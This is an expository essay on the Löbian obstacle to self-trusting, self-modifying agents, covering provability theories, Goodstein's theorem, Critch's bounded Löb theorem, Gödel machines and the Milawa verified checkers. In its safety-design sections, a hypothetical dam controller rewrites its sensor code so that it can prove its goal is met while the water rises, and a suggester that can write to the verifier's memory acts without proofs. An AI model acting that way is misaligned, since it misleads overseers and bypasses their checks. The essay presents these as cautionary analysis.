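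Those of us who use T generally believe that it is sound, so it seems natural to give the parent the same belief. In the discussion of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, one commenter objects that adding a belief in the soundness of a logic L produces a new system, L′, which does not include a belief in its own soundness. An agent with L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that share its additional belief, so it cannot trust itself. The reply is that the successor does not need this belief, because the parent only has to trust actions that the successor bases on proofs in L.

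The reply is correct for a successor that only sets registers. But a successor that will build another agent of the same kind must be able to trust that agent's proofs, so it needs the additional belief as well. The parent then faces the same problem again, because it has to trust proofs in L′.

The theories can be set out in order. Let T+1 be T with the soundness schema for T added, in a form that allows φ to contain a variable:

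∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n))

Here □φ(n) means that T proves the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for n into φ. The variable lets an agent make a claim about infinitely many sentences at once. (The theory T* described earlier has a separate axiom for each sentence and is slightly weaker.)

A parent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. The parent proves from the design that the successor will choose x and y only if T proves Good(x, y). It then uses one of the axioms that T+1 adds to T to conclude that Good(x, y) is true. This argument covers every pair, so the parent doesn't have to solve the puzzle itself. The parent builds the successor, which sets the registers to 2 and 6 and earns the $20.

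The successor has no soundness schema for T, so it cannot approve another agent that reasons in T. For a longer line of agents, the first one needs a stronger theory. T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1 added, T+3 is T+2 with the schema for T+2 added, and so on. A parent that reasons in T+3 can build a successor that uses T+2, which can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T.

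That fourth agent might still be able to approve a weaker successor. PA, for example, proves the soundness of each theory that restricts PA's induction axioms to formulas below some fixed complexity. But each successor would still be weaker than the agent that approved it.

### Why infinitely many levels do not help

A parent could start with all these theories at once by using T+ω, which combines the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. It could then approve a successor that uses T+n for any finite n, however large, but not one that uses T+ω, because Löb's theorem applies to T+ω as it does to T. The parent therefore has to choose some finite n for its successor, and the number goes down with each agent after that.

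Adding the soundness schema for T+ω gives T+(ω+1), and the process can continue through T+(ω+2) to T+(ω·2) and far beyond. The labels are *ordinals*, which extend counting past all the finite numbers. A machine can use only the ordinals for which it has a suitable notation, because it has to recognise the axioms. A parent can approve a successor whose theory has a smaller ordinal label than the parent's.

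The line of agents still has to end, because every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member. If the line went on for ever, with each agent's ordinal smaller than the one before, those ordinals would have no smallest member. T+ω sets no limit in advance on how many agents can follow, since the first successor can have any finite n.

The practical importance of this is less clear. An agent that replaced itself once a second for 100 years would need about 3.2 billion levels, and T+10,000,000,000 takes hardly more space to write down than T+1. An engineer whose only concern was running out of levels could start with a very large number.

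Even a trivial change, such as correcting one line of code, uses up a level, just as installing a new proof searcher does. The agent cannot regain that level, because doing so would mean approving a theory stronger than its own. An agent near the bottom would have to refuse changes that its ancestors could easily have made.

### What the weaker agents cannot prove

With each step down, the agent can also prove less mathematics, and Goodstein's theorem is an example of what it can lose. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way. The next term comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1. That term is then written in the same way using powers of 3, every 3 becomes a 4, 1 is subtracted again, and so on.

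If we begin with 3, which is 2 + 1, changing the 2 to a 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. The sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we begin with 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence also reaches zero, but the number of steps it takes has more than 120 million digits.

The proof that all such sequences end uses ordinals again. In each number, replace the current base with ω:

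| Number | Written in its base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |

Changing the base makes the number larger but has no effect on the ordinal, while subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Since ordinals cannot keep getting smaller forever, the sequence must reach zero. For the same reason, the line of agents cannot go on forever.

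Let H(n) be the statement that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches zero. PA proves H(n) for each particular n, and it also proves that it can do so for every n, which is written ∀n □H(n). But Kirby and Paris showed that PA does not prove ∀n H(n), which is Goodstein's theorem. PA+1 has the axiom ∀n (□H(n) → H(n)), so it proves the theorem in one more step. The schema needs the variable, because adding separate axioms for individual sentences would not be enough.

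Now suppose that after the agent acts, somebody will pick a number, and the agent will earn the $20 only if the Goodstein sequence from that number would eventually reach zero. Otherwise it will lose $1,000. A parent with PA+1 can prove that setting the registers to 2 and 6 is safe. Its successor has only PA and cannot prove this, so it leaves the registers alone and gives up a certain $20, even though the parent built it as an improvement on itself.

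Few engineering problems depend on Goodstein's theorem, and a successor that is weaker in this sense could still be far more useful because it runs a thousand times faster. This weakness matters more when the agent has to assess other agents, because it cannot prove that its own theory is sound.

Logicians have found theories that let every agent in an endless line trust its successor without this loss, but each theory has its own drawbacks. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* warns that the strongest fixes lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can make an agent put off a task indefinitely because it always trusts a later agent to do it.

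### Agents with limited resources

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real successor can read only proofs that fit in its memory. This raises the question of whether the limit removes the obstacle.

Suppose the successor's checker rejects any proof longer than k characters, and let □ₖφ mean that T has a proof of φ of at most k characters. For a particular k, only finitely many texts need checking, so T can prove □ₖφ → φ by the same kind of calculation that lets PA prove Proof(n, φ) → φ for a particular n. The parent can therefore show that this limited successor will never choose 3 and 5.

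The difficulty is the length of the parent's proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 1,000 characters, the parent would have about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts to check one at a time. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that PA can prove that no PA proof of up to k characters reaches a contradiction, using a proof whose length grows only as a polynomial in k. That is enough for the registers. But because the length still grows, a parent with a fixed limit on its own proofs cannot use this method to approve successors with ever higher limits, which are the ones it would most like to build.

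Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f(k) be the limit on proof length. A single proof of p(k) that covers every k would be much more convenient than a separate proof for each. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that Löb's theorem has a counterpart for this case.

*Parametric bounded Löb's theorem: if T ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).*

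The theorem holds under these conditions:

- T is a first-order theory that can represent every computable function.
- It can write a number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does, and its proofs can introduce abbreviations.
- A computable function E limits how much proofs grow when T reasons about them. If φ has a proof of k characters, then T can prove □ₖφ in at most E(k) characters. T must also prove that □ₖφ implies the existence of a proof of □ₖφ that is no longer than E(k).
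- The function f is computable and grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c.

Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical theorem provers. If so, the last condition only requires f to grow faster than log k. A limit of k characters meets this condition because k grows much faster than its logarithm. When k is one million, for example, log₂ k is only about 20.

The logarithm appears because a proof about a particular k must contain k, which takes about log k characters to write. Critch's proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but counts characters. It constructs a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). In T, a proof of ψ(k) with at most g(k) characters can be turned into a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) characters, and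 the assumption then gives p(k). A single proof of fixed length therefore establishes ψ(k) for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. This satisfies the condition in ψ(k), so p(k) follows.

To apply the theorem to the registers, let p(k) be Good(3, 5) for every k, and let f(k) be k. If the parent had a single proof that, for every k, a successor with limit k is right whenever it proves Good(3, 5), then by the theorem T would prove Good(3, 5), which is false. A consistent T therefore has no such proof. Limited resources do let the parent approve a successor with a particular limit, though approval takes more resources as the limit rises, but they do not let it approve successors with every limit at once. The theorem does not give the size of k̂, so it does not determine how many resources approval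 would take for any particular machine.

Critch used the theorem for a different purpose, in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the players are programs that can read each other's code. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. His program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough, though one might expect both to run out of proofs to try. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none of them gave both the right answer and a valid argument for it.

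For a large enough limit, the two copies cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate when the limit is k. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, each program will find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The condition of the theorem therefore holds, and T proves p(k) for all large k. FairBot's rule makes p(k) true once such a proof exists, but no rule about what a successor does with a proof can change the product of 3 and 5.

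### What the obstacle means for AI

Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for an agent that must prove its successor sound before it acts. A program can still copy itself or run a successor that it cannot prove sound, and programmers already build and modify systems without such proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that this difficulty will prevent anyone from building AI.

A commenter on the announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* had understood MIRI's position differently, thinking that its staff expected, by default, to have to solve the problem before they could build a "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that can be relied on to benefit people. This claim is narrower than the claim that the problem stands in the way of AI in general. It depends on whether a safe system would need to justify its own changes by formal proof, and MIRI considered it unlikely that real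 agents would base their behaviour entirely on such proofs. MIRI used proofs because it knew of no better formal model of how an agent might reason about a successor without predicting the successor's actions.

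## Why replacing the substrate calls for trust that staying put does not

The parent in the register puzzle can act on its own proofs, but it cannot approve a second machine that would use the same proofs in the same way. This seems odd, because if T is good enough for the parent to act on today, it ought to be good enough for a replacement tomorrow. The reason is that the parent has to prove different things in the two cases.

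### Using a theory and vouching for it

When the agent finds a proof of Good(2, 6), it sets the registers. It never has to state or prove the sentence "if T proves Good(2, 6), then Good(2, 6)", because acting on a proof is part of how it works. An agent that runs for a century may use a million proofs this way, one at a time.

The criterion of action applies when the agent replaces its checker, but not when it carries on as before, because carrying on does not count as an action for this agent. Before replacing its checker, the agent therefore needs a proof that the replacement will serve its goal. This depends on everything the new checker will accept, including sentences that neither machine has checked yet. The agent needs one theorem in advance that covers every case, whereas if it kept its current checker it would need only separate theorems as the cases came up.

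None of this makes staying put any safer. If T has a false axiom, the agent that keeps running will act on false conclusions just as its replacement would. A shopkeeper may think about accuracy only when buying new scales, but the old ones could have been wrong for years.

### When staying put needs trust as well

The asymmetry disappears once an agent has to evaluate its own future. Suppose the agent can lock the registers tonight, which earns nothing and risks nothing, or leave them open so that it can work on the puzzle tomorrow. Its machinery stays the same either way. But to prove that leaving them open cannot lose $1,000, the agent must show that any numbers it chooses tomorrow will be good. It can prove from its own code that it will act only on a proof in T, but to conclude that the numbers will be good, it needs the soundness schema, just as it would for a successor. The agent lacks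 *reflective trust*, meaning that when it examines its own design, it cannot approve of acting on that design's conclusions.

A Gödel machine is always in this position, because its target theorem compares a rewrite with carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares treat a machine that does nothing as one that rewrites itself into an identical machine, and they argue that the obstacle then affects both sides of the comparison. If the rewrite installs another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the old machine cannot prove that the new one is consistent. It cannot prove its own consistency either. An inconsistent machine can prove every target theorem, so it would carry out any rewrite its searcher proposed with a suitable proof, and that might happen to be the best rewrite of all. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that the rewrite it is considering is strictly better than waiting.

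That argument does not cover every case. In Schmidhuber's lever example, each cycle without a press loses a reward that the machine can never recover, whatever its searcher later proves. The machine can therefore put an upper limit on the value of waiting without assuming that its axioms are consistent. Such a limit is much harder to find when waiting loses little reward.

### Two claims about a new machine

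Let Acc(φ) mean that a new device accepts the sentence φ. The parent wants to prove Acc(φ) → φ, and the natural route has two steps:

Acc(φ) → □φ

□φ → φ

The first line is the *implementation claim* that the device accepts a sentence only if T proves it, which concerns how a program or circuit works. The second line is the soundness schema for T. In the register puzzle, the parent could prove the implementation claim by inspecting the successor's design, but Löb's theorem prevented it from proving the soundness schema.

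A device can accept a false sentence because it checks proofs incorrectly or because its theory proves something false. A faulty checker might accept "3 times 5 is 12", although T does not prove it. A perfect checker for PA with the added axiom □⊥ will accept "PA proves a contradiction", as it should, because the axiom states exactly that, but the sentence is false. An engineer could find the first fault by examining the device, but not the second, which is in the theory.

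A device that accepts nothing satisfies the implementation claim, so the claim does not guarantee that the device is useful. A parent that wants a capable successor must also show that the device accepts enough, for example every proof in T up to a certain length. This is another claim about a mechanism, and Löb's theorem does not prevent the parent from proving it.

Both claims appear in the model that Fallenstein and Soares studied. Their agent has a *suggester*, which is clever but not fully trustworthy, and a *verifier*. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action, such as doing nothing. If the verifier accepts the proof, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent will do at least as well, in expectation, as it would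 by taking the default.

Suppose the proposed action would replace the agent's suggester, verifier and default. The agent first needs a proof that the new default is no worse than the old one, which depends on how the world works. By reading the new code, it can also prove the implementation claim, that in every situation the new agent will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action is in fact at least as good, the agent needs the soundness schema for these sentences. But if T proved the schema for all of them, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the new default would have to be the worst policy available.

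### What each layer requires

The form of the implementation claim depends on what the agent replaces. The table informally divides the substrate into four layers, but a real computer has many more.

| Layer | Example of a change | What the parent must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | the same software moves to a new processor | the processor carries out each instruction as its specification requires |
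| Interpreter | a new program runs the checker's code | the checker gives the same results as before |
| Proof checker | a faster checker for T replaces the old one | the new checker accepts a sentence only if T proves it |
| Theory | the checker switches from T to T′ | whatever T′ proves is true, or T already proves it |

For the top three layers, this is enough to show that the new device still implements T. If the parent must also prove that the device's conclusions are true, it needs the soundness schema for T, even if only the processor has changed.

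The parent needs premises about the processor because arithmetic alone cannot establish what the hardware will do. The parent can therefore prove only that the checker will work if those premises are correct. The layers above the hardware depend on the same premises, because a perfect checker on a faulty processor may still accept a false sentence.

**Interpreter.** A new interpreter can change what a checker accepts even if the checker's code stays the same. Suppose the checker represents sentences by the code numbers described earlier, and the new interpreter stores whole numbers in 64 bits, restarting from zero after the largest value that fits. The code for 0 = 0 is 810, and the eighteen-digit code for 0′ + 0′ = 0′′ also fits, but the codes for many slightly longer sentences do not. The checker may therefore confuse two different sentences and accept one because of a proof of the other.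 The parent can rule this out by proving that the two interpreters produce the same result at every step of the checker's work, and this proof does not depend on whether T is sound.

A new proof checker need not work the same way as the old one. It might accept an equation such as 127 × 43 = 5,461 after multiplying the numbers directly, without requiring a formal proof. T can prove this shortcut is harmless because it can prove that every equation that passes this test has a formal proof.

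Another shortcut looks just as harmless but causes trouble. Suppose the new checker may accept φ whenever it has a proof of □φ. If T is sound, this adds nothing, because a proof of □φ means that □φ is true, and so T proves φ anyway. The new checker accepts exactly the same sentences as the old one. But to prove the implementation claim for it, T would have to prove □□φ → □φ for every φ. With ⊥ for φ, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, which is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T could prove it only by also proving □⊥, which is false. Löb's theorem can therefore block an implementation claim too, when the new checker uses a shortcut that is safe only because T is sound. (Engineers have replaced proof checkers with verified ones whose implementation claims do not run into this problem.)

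**Theory.** If the parent adds a theorem of T as a new axiom, it can show that the change adds no new conclusions, because any proof that uses the axiom becomes a proof in T once the theorem's own proof is put in front. This covers the derived theorems that Schmidhuber's machine might add to its axioms.

An axiom that T does not prove may be true and useful, as Goodstein's theorem would be for an agent that reasons in PA, but the agent cannot prove that it is true. Sometimes the agent can prove that the new theory is consistent if the old one is. This does not show that the axiom is true, because PA can prove the same about PA with the added axiom □⊥, which is false.

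### When hardware axioms become false

All of a Gödel machine's information about its processor comes from its hardware axioms. For example, one axiom is that the 64-bit instruction pointer normally increases by 1. This axiom applies for as long as the machine runs, so it rules out a new processor that executes two instructions per cycle and moves the pointer by 2.

Suppose the machine controls a robot arm and installs such a processor at cycle 1,000,000. The axiom was false even before the swap, because it also covered the cycles after the swap. The machine would also have trouble proving that the swap was worthwhile, since its axioms imply that the pointer will always move by 1.

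After the swap, the machine may start to prove contradictions. Suppose the axioms imply that a counter will hold 500 at a certain cycle, but the faster processor has brought it to 1,000. When the machine reads the counter with `state2theorem`, it adds this value to its proof. The proof now contains a contradiction, from which the ordinary rules of inference can derive any sentence, including a target theorem for whatever is in `switchprog`.

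Schmidhuber's suggestion that a machine might spend ten years building faster hardware works well if the new computer stands beside the old one, because the hardware axioms remain true of the old processor and the environment axioms can cover the new one. To replace its own processor, the machine needs axioms that apply only while that processor is in place, and a description of the next one. It may be able to derive this description if its environment axioms contain enough physics. It could not simply copy the manufacturer's data sheet into its axioms, because `state2theorem` would establish only that the sheet contains certain words, not that they are true.

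The probabilistic version of the machine avoids some of these contradictions. Schmidhuber points out that a prediction with a probability below 1 does not necessarily contradict an unexpected observation. If the pointer had a 99.9999% chance of moving by 1, the counter's value would be very improbable, but the machine could not use it to prove every statement.

The machine's expectations would still be wrong, though. If the axioms treat errors as independent, each with a one-in-a-million chance, then ten in a row have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, but even after seeing them the machine would still expect the pointer to move by 1 at the next step. To learn from what it sees, it needs axioms that allow for the possibility that somebody has changed the processor.

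The theorems of such a machine can be doubted for two reasons. First, a theory can prove that a processor makes one error in a million steps, but the processor may have made an error while checking that proof. Schmidhuber recognises that the proof checker has to allow for such errors but does not explain how, and small errors call for an account of trust based on probabilities. Second, the soundness schema would remain unproved even if the processor never made an error.

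### A searcher that runs twice as fast

Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He suggests it may be easy to prove that the change is worth the negligible time it takes, without working out the utility of either making the change or leaving the code as it is. Whether this is right depends on what the machine does with the time it saves.

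Suppose a searcher tests one rewrite per cycle from a fixed list. It keeps the first one it can prove useful, and the machine installs it at cycle 1,000. A new searcher tests the same rewrites in the same order, but at two per cycle.

If the list has 800 entries, the old searcher finishes by cycle 800 and the new one by cycle 400. Both keep the same rewrite, and the machine installs it at the same time in either case. The machine can prove this by matching the two searches step by step, without having to establish that any of the theorems they find are true. If the axioms are inconsistent, both searchers will make the same mistake. If the faster searcher uses no more resources to run, the change does not make things worse, so the relaxed target theorem follows.

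The machine can even prove a strict improvement if it spends the 400 spare cycles on something whose value it can calculate, such as pressing a lever for one unit of reward each time. This is the best case for Schmidhuber's claim, but the gain is limited. If a machine divides its time equally between searching and acting, even a searcher that took no time would only double the time for acting.

Now suppose the list never ends. By cycle 1,000 the old searcher has tested 1,000 rewrites and the new one has tested 2,000. If neither finds anything in the first thousand, the new searcher may install one of the second thousand, which is its advantage. To show that this will do no harm, the machine must prove for each of these rewrites that if its axioms prove the rewrite useful, then it is useful. These statements are again instances of the soundness schema. The machine could test the second thousand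 itself, but it would have to do so at the old speed, and the new searcher was meant to make that search faster.

Even if every theorem the machine proves is true, finding more proofs sooner may not be better. Schmidhuber notes that the same proof technique can produce different proofs at different times, because it may read inputs from the environment. A fast searcher might try a technique and move on before a crucial input arrives, while a slower one might try it just after. So to know that faster search is better, the machine would also need to know something about its search and its environment.

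Most people would argue that the new searcher is better because it will find more improvements, and that argument fails. There might still be another way to justify the faster searcher. The machine only has to show that the new searcher is safe in cases where it reaches the second thousand without having found anything in the first, and this extra information could conceivably help. It is hard to say how much, because proving anything about the future behaviour of a Gödel machine is difficult.

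The loss could be large, because speed-ups compound. A machine might set aside half its life for searching. It spends a quarter of its life finding a way to double its searcher's speed, the next eighth finding a way to double it again, then the next sixteenth, and so on. Each period is half as long as the one before, but the searcher runs twice as fast, so the amount of searching is the same each time. After ten periods, the machine has done as much searching as the original searcher could do in two and a half lifetimes, compared with half a lifetime without the speed-ups.

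### Judging internal changes by a different standard

An agent can avoid the obstacle by using two criteria. Before taking an action b in the outside world, it must still prove b → G. Before changing its own machinery, it must prove only that the new machinery will never take an action b unless □(b → G). In other words, it must prove that the new machinery's actions will be *provably* good, but it does not have to infer from this that they will be good.

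This *split criterion* lets the agent approve an exact copy of itself, a new checker for T, or the faster searcher. If T is sound, every action that the agent or its later versions take will achieve G. The designers can see this from outside, for the same reason they trusted the first version.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle, which requires a single criterion for all actions, including internal changes, rules out this solution. The requirement has a practical basis, because an agent with two criteria has to know which one applies, and for a physical agent this is often unclear.

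Suppose an agent wants to buy a new processor for $300. Paying a shop is an action in the world, so the agent should have to prove that the purchase achieves its goal. It cannot prove this if the benefit depends on what it will later prove using the new processor. If it treats the purchase as an internal change instead, it needs to prove only that the processor will run its checker correctly. The same proof would justify paying $300,000, because the criterion for internal changes does not include cost. Judging the payment and the installation separately would not help, because the payment makes no sense without the installation.

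An agent might write a maintenance program to rewrite its code overnight instead of editing the code itself. If this counts as an outside action, the agent cannot approve it, even though it could make the same edits directly. An agent that treats its own machinery as separate from the outside world may also assume that outside actions will leave that machinery unchanged. It could then approve a maintenance program that deletes its proof checker while tidying up the disk.

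The agent's own machinery is equally hard to define when the agent is, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, just another physical system. A copy on the next desk could do everything a copy in the same box could. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving system might one day spread itself over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. In their model, one choice determines both the agent's action in the world, such as moving a robot arm, and the state it leaves itself in.

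### Hard-wired goals

A designer who accepts the split criterion might store the goal in memory that the agent cannot change, as a safeguard, but the stored goal would still have an effect only through the code that reads it.

A program that controls a dam might have the read-only goal of keeping a variable called `level` below 50. Another part of the program calculates `level` from a sensor in the reservoir. If the program replaces this part with a version that smooths out noise by reporting the average over the past year, `level` could still be 35 after heavy rain has raised the water to 60 metres. The program could then prove that it is meeting its goal, which has not changed.

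The split criterion would allow this change because the new program acts only on proofs that `level` will stay below 50. Under a single criterion, the old program would have to evaluate the change using the current meaning of `level`, and it could not show that the water would stay below 50 metres. Schmidhuber's machine likewise evaluates any replacement by its old utility function, so that function needs no special protection.

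### Keeping one part fixed

A more cautious proposal is to keep a fixed *meta-level*, a part of the system that governs changes to the rest and never changes. Everything below it could improve a great deal, and the designers would have a stable part to reason about. The designers, rather than the system, would vouch for the theory.

How much a fixed part slows the agent depends on which part the designers fix. Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), the initial solver in the lever example, has a fixed proof searcher. Schmidhuber objects that it can never get rid of its own slowdown, which he expects to be far greater than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A fixed proof checker would slow the agent much less, since checking a proof is quick compared with finding one. In the design with a suggester and a verifier, the designers could let the suggester change freely, with no proof that the changes are good, because its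 proposals still have to pass the same verifier.

The suggester-verifier design is a version of the split criterion, with the boundary built into the machine instead of left to the agent's judgement. It works as long as the suggester can affect the world only through the verifier. Designers may find that hard to guarantee if the suggester is a powerful program they do not understand, especially if it contains processes with aims of their own. For example, a suggester that could write to the verifier's memory could act without supplying proofs.

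The obstacle also returns when the system builds something that will work on its own. A rover on Mars with its own copy of the verifier is a new agent, and the system on Earth cannot prove that the rover's conclusions will be true. If the rover has to send each proof home for checking, it may wait more than 40 minutes for an answer. The fixed part will also wear out eventually, and somebody will have to approve a replacement. These may be acceptable limitations for a system that stays in one building under human supervision. The designers then have to approve new verifiers themselves, and how the system could do so remains an open question. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look instead for conditions under which agents will keep their properties over time. They study agents that maximise expected utility because proof-based agents run into Löb's theorem.

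Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that whatever carries out a modification must stay unmodified at least until the change is complete, which suggests that every self-modifying system needs some fixed part. By this account, a Gödel machine relies on a fixed background to prove that a change is beneficial, and systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on fixed benchmarks. If a system can also change its evaluator, either another evaluator has to judge that change, and so on without end, or somebody has to declare one evaluator fixed.

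Perrier mainly asks what makes a system the same system after a change. He represents its possible states as vectors and uses three operators on them. U updates the system, D distinguishes one kind of state from another, and R is the system's representation of itself. An operator is stable under an update if it commutes with U, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. Perrier proves that if R is built from D, and D does not commute with U, then R usually does not commute with U either.

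A system with two states, a and b, can show this. Let U swap the states, and let D keep a and discard b. Starting from a, applying D and then U gives b, while applying U and then D gives nothing. If the system's representation of itself is D alone, the update U disrupts it. But the theorem allows for exceptions because a representation that keeps both states commutes with U, even if it combines D with a matching test for b.

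The argument for a fixed part is more convincing for a single change than for a series. In Schmidhuber's design, the current searcher and axioms must evaluate the next version, but that version may have a different searcher, which then evaluates the one after it, so no part of the software has to persist through every change. Perrier's formal result also does not remove the Löbian obstacle. An exact copy of the parent would pass any reasonable test of identity, but the parent still could not prove that the copy's conclusions will be true.

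## What verified proof checkers show about changing the checker

Programmers have built a proof checker that replaces itself with better ones, and several others with machine-checked proofs of their own correctness. These programs show how much of a substrate change a proof can certify in practice. That depends on which theory the proof uses and which layers of the system it covers. A theorem about a checker's source code does not cover the compiler, and even a theorem about its machine code does not cover the chip.

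### Milawa's eleven checkers

A proof checker that accepts only the most primitive steps is easy to trust but tedious to use. Adding powerful automation makes it much more convenient, but also much more likely to contain a mistake. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, which starts as a simple checker and becomes a powerful prover by replacing its checker ten times. The simple checker is Level 1, and the final prover, Level 11, can simplify a formula, split a problem into cases and apply a library of earlier theorems in a single step.

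Milawa depends on a small program, the kernel, which has about 1,700 lines of Lisp code. The first 800 define the Level 1 checker, a function called `logic.proofp`, which tests whether each step of a proof follows one of the rules of Milawa's logic. The rest is mainly a loop that handles four commands. `verify` checks a proof and records the theorem, `def` and `witness` introduce new functions, and `switch` installs a new checker.

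A user who wants to install a checker first defines it as a function in Milawa's own logic, then proves a formula about it called the *fidelity claim*. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give the claim in roughly this form:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x, then there is a p such that `logic.proofp` accepts p, and p has the same conclusion as x

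Here x is a proof in the new checker's format, and p is a fully detailed Level 1 proof. If □φ means that φ has a Level 1 proof, the claim is Acc(φ) → □φ for every φ, which is the implementation claim for the new checker.

### From provability to provability

Löb's theorem restricts proofs of □φ → φ, a statement whose conclusion is φ itself. The fidelity claim's conclusion is □φ, so the user can prove the claim by showing how to construct a Level 1 proof of φ, without considering whether φ is true.

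For example, Level 2 has a rule that turns A ∨ B ("A or B") into B ∨ A. Level 1 has no such rule, but it has a short derivation of the same result. It accepts ¬A ∨ A for any formula A, and its cut rule derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. When C is A, the cut rule gives B ∨ A.

1. A ∨ B (given)
2. ¬A ∨ A (accepted for any A)
3. B ∨ A (cut, from lines 1 and 2)

Davis wrote a function that takes any Level 1 proof of A ∨ B and extends it in this way. He then proved that Level 1 accepts the extended proof and that its conclusion is B ∨ A. This theorem is about how a program arranges symbols, so it would hold even if some of Milawa's axioms were false.

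Each of Level 2's 26 new rules needs a similar argument that if its premises have Level 1 proofs, so does its conclusion. Together, these arguments show that every Level 2 proof has a Level 1 counterpart. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the counterpart, because knowing that it exists is enough.

The reduction in proof size is large. Davis and Myreen tried to construct a proof of the same moderately difficult theorem at every level. The table gives some of the results, with proof size measured in pairs, the small units of memory from which Lisp builds lists.

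| Level | New steps | Size (million pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primitive rules only | attempt failed | – |
| 2 | basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 10 | conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

The Level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. A new level does not speed up every proof, though, and this one took slightly longer to check at Level 5 than at Level 4. The kernel does not require a new checker to improve on the old one, and would even install a checker that rejected everything.

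### The rule that makes the switch

Once the kernel has recorded the fidelity claim as a theorem, it accepts the `switch` command and uses the new checker from then on. It never has to prove that the claim's provability implies its truth. Davis wrote the rule for switching into the kernel's command loop, which lies outside Milawa's logic, and none of the four commands can change it. The part of the system that governs changes to the checker is therefore fixed, as cautious designers might want.

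The rule always compares a new checker with Level 1. Level 2, for example, checks a proof that Level 3 accepts only what Level 1 could prove. Each new checker also accepts every kind of proof step that the previous one accepted. If we ignore limits on time and memory, all eleven checkers therefore accept exactly the same theorems, whereas each agent in the descent from T+3 to T can prove less than the one before it.

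The rule is safe only if sentences have proofs whenever the theory proves that they do. A kernel with the same rule could instead reason in PA with the added axiom □⊥, which states that PA proves a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, this theory proves that every sentence has a proof, and therefore proves the fidelity claim for any checker. The kernel could then install a checker that accepts 0 = 1, even though the kernel's theory is consistent.

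To rule this out, the designers need to know that whenever the theory proves that a proof exists, there really is one. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot establish this about itself in general. Davis compares having a prover verify its own fidelity to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" He relied instead on what he calls the social process of mathematics, in which people read the definition of the logic and the code of the simple checker to look for mistakes.

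He used Level 11 to find the fidelity proofs, before there was any reason to trust it. This was harmless because he then translated the proofs so that Level 1 could check the one for Level 2, Level 2 could check the one for Level 3, and so on. If Level 11 had produced a faulty proof, a lower level would have rejected it. The proof for Level 2 alone involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB. The complete set has 13,563 theorems.

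The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but after the switch the kernel runs a Lisp program. To keep the two matched, Milawa creates a Lisp function with the same body for each new definition in the logic. The kernel also stops users from redefining its own functions, since a user could otherwise prove the fidelity of one checker and run another.

### Down to the machine code

After the dissertation, the kernel still depended on human review, and it ran on ordinary Lisp systems that nobody had verified. Davis and Myreen addressed both problems with HOL4, a separate theorem prover for higher-order logic, which allows general statements about sets and functions as well as individual objects. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they built for this purpose, executes the code correctly. Jitawa has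 about 8,200 verified x86 machine instructions.

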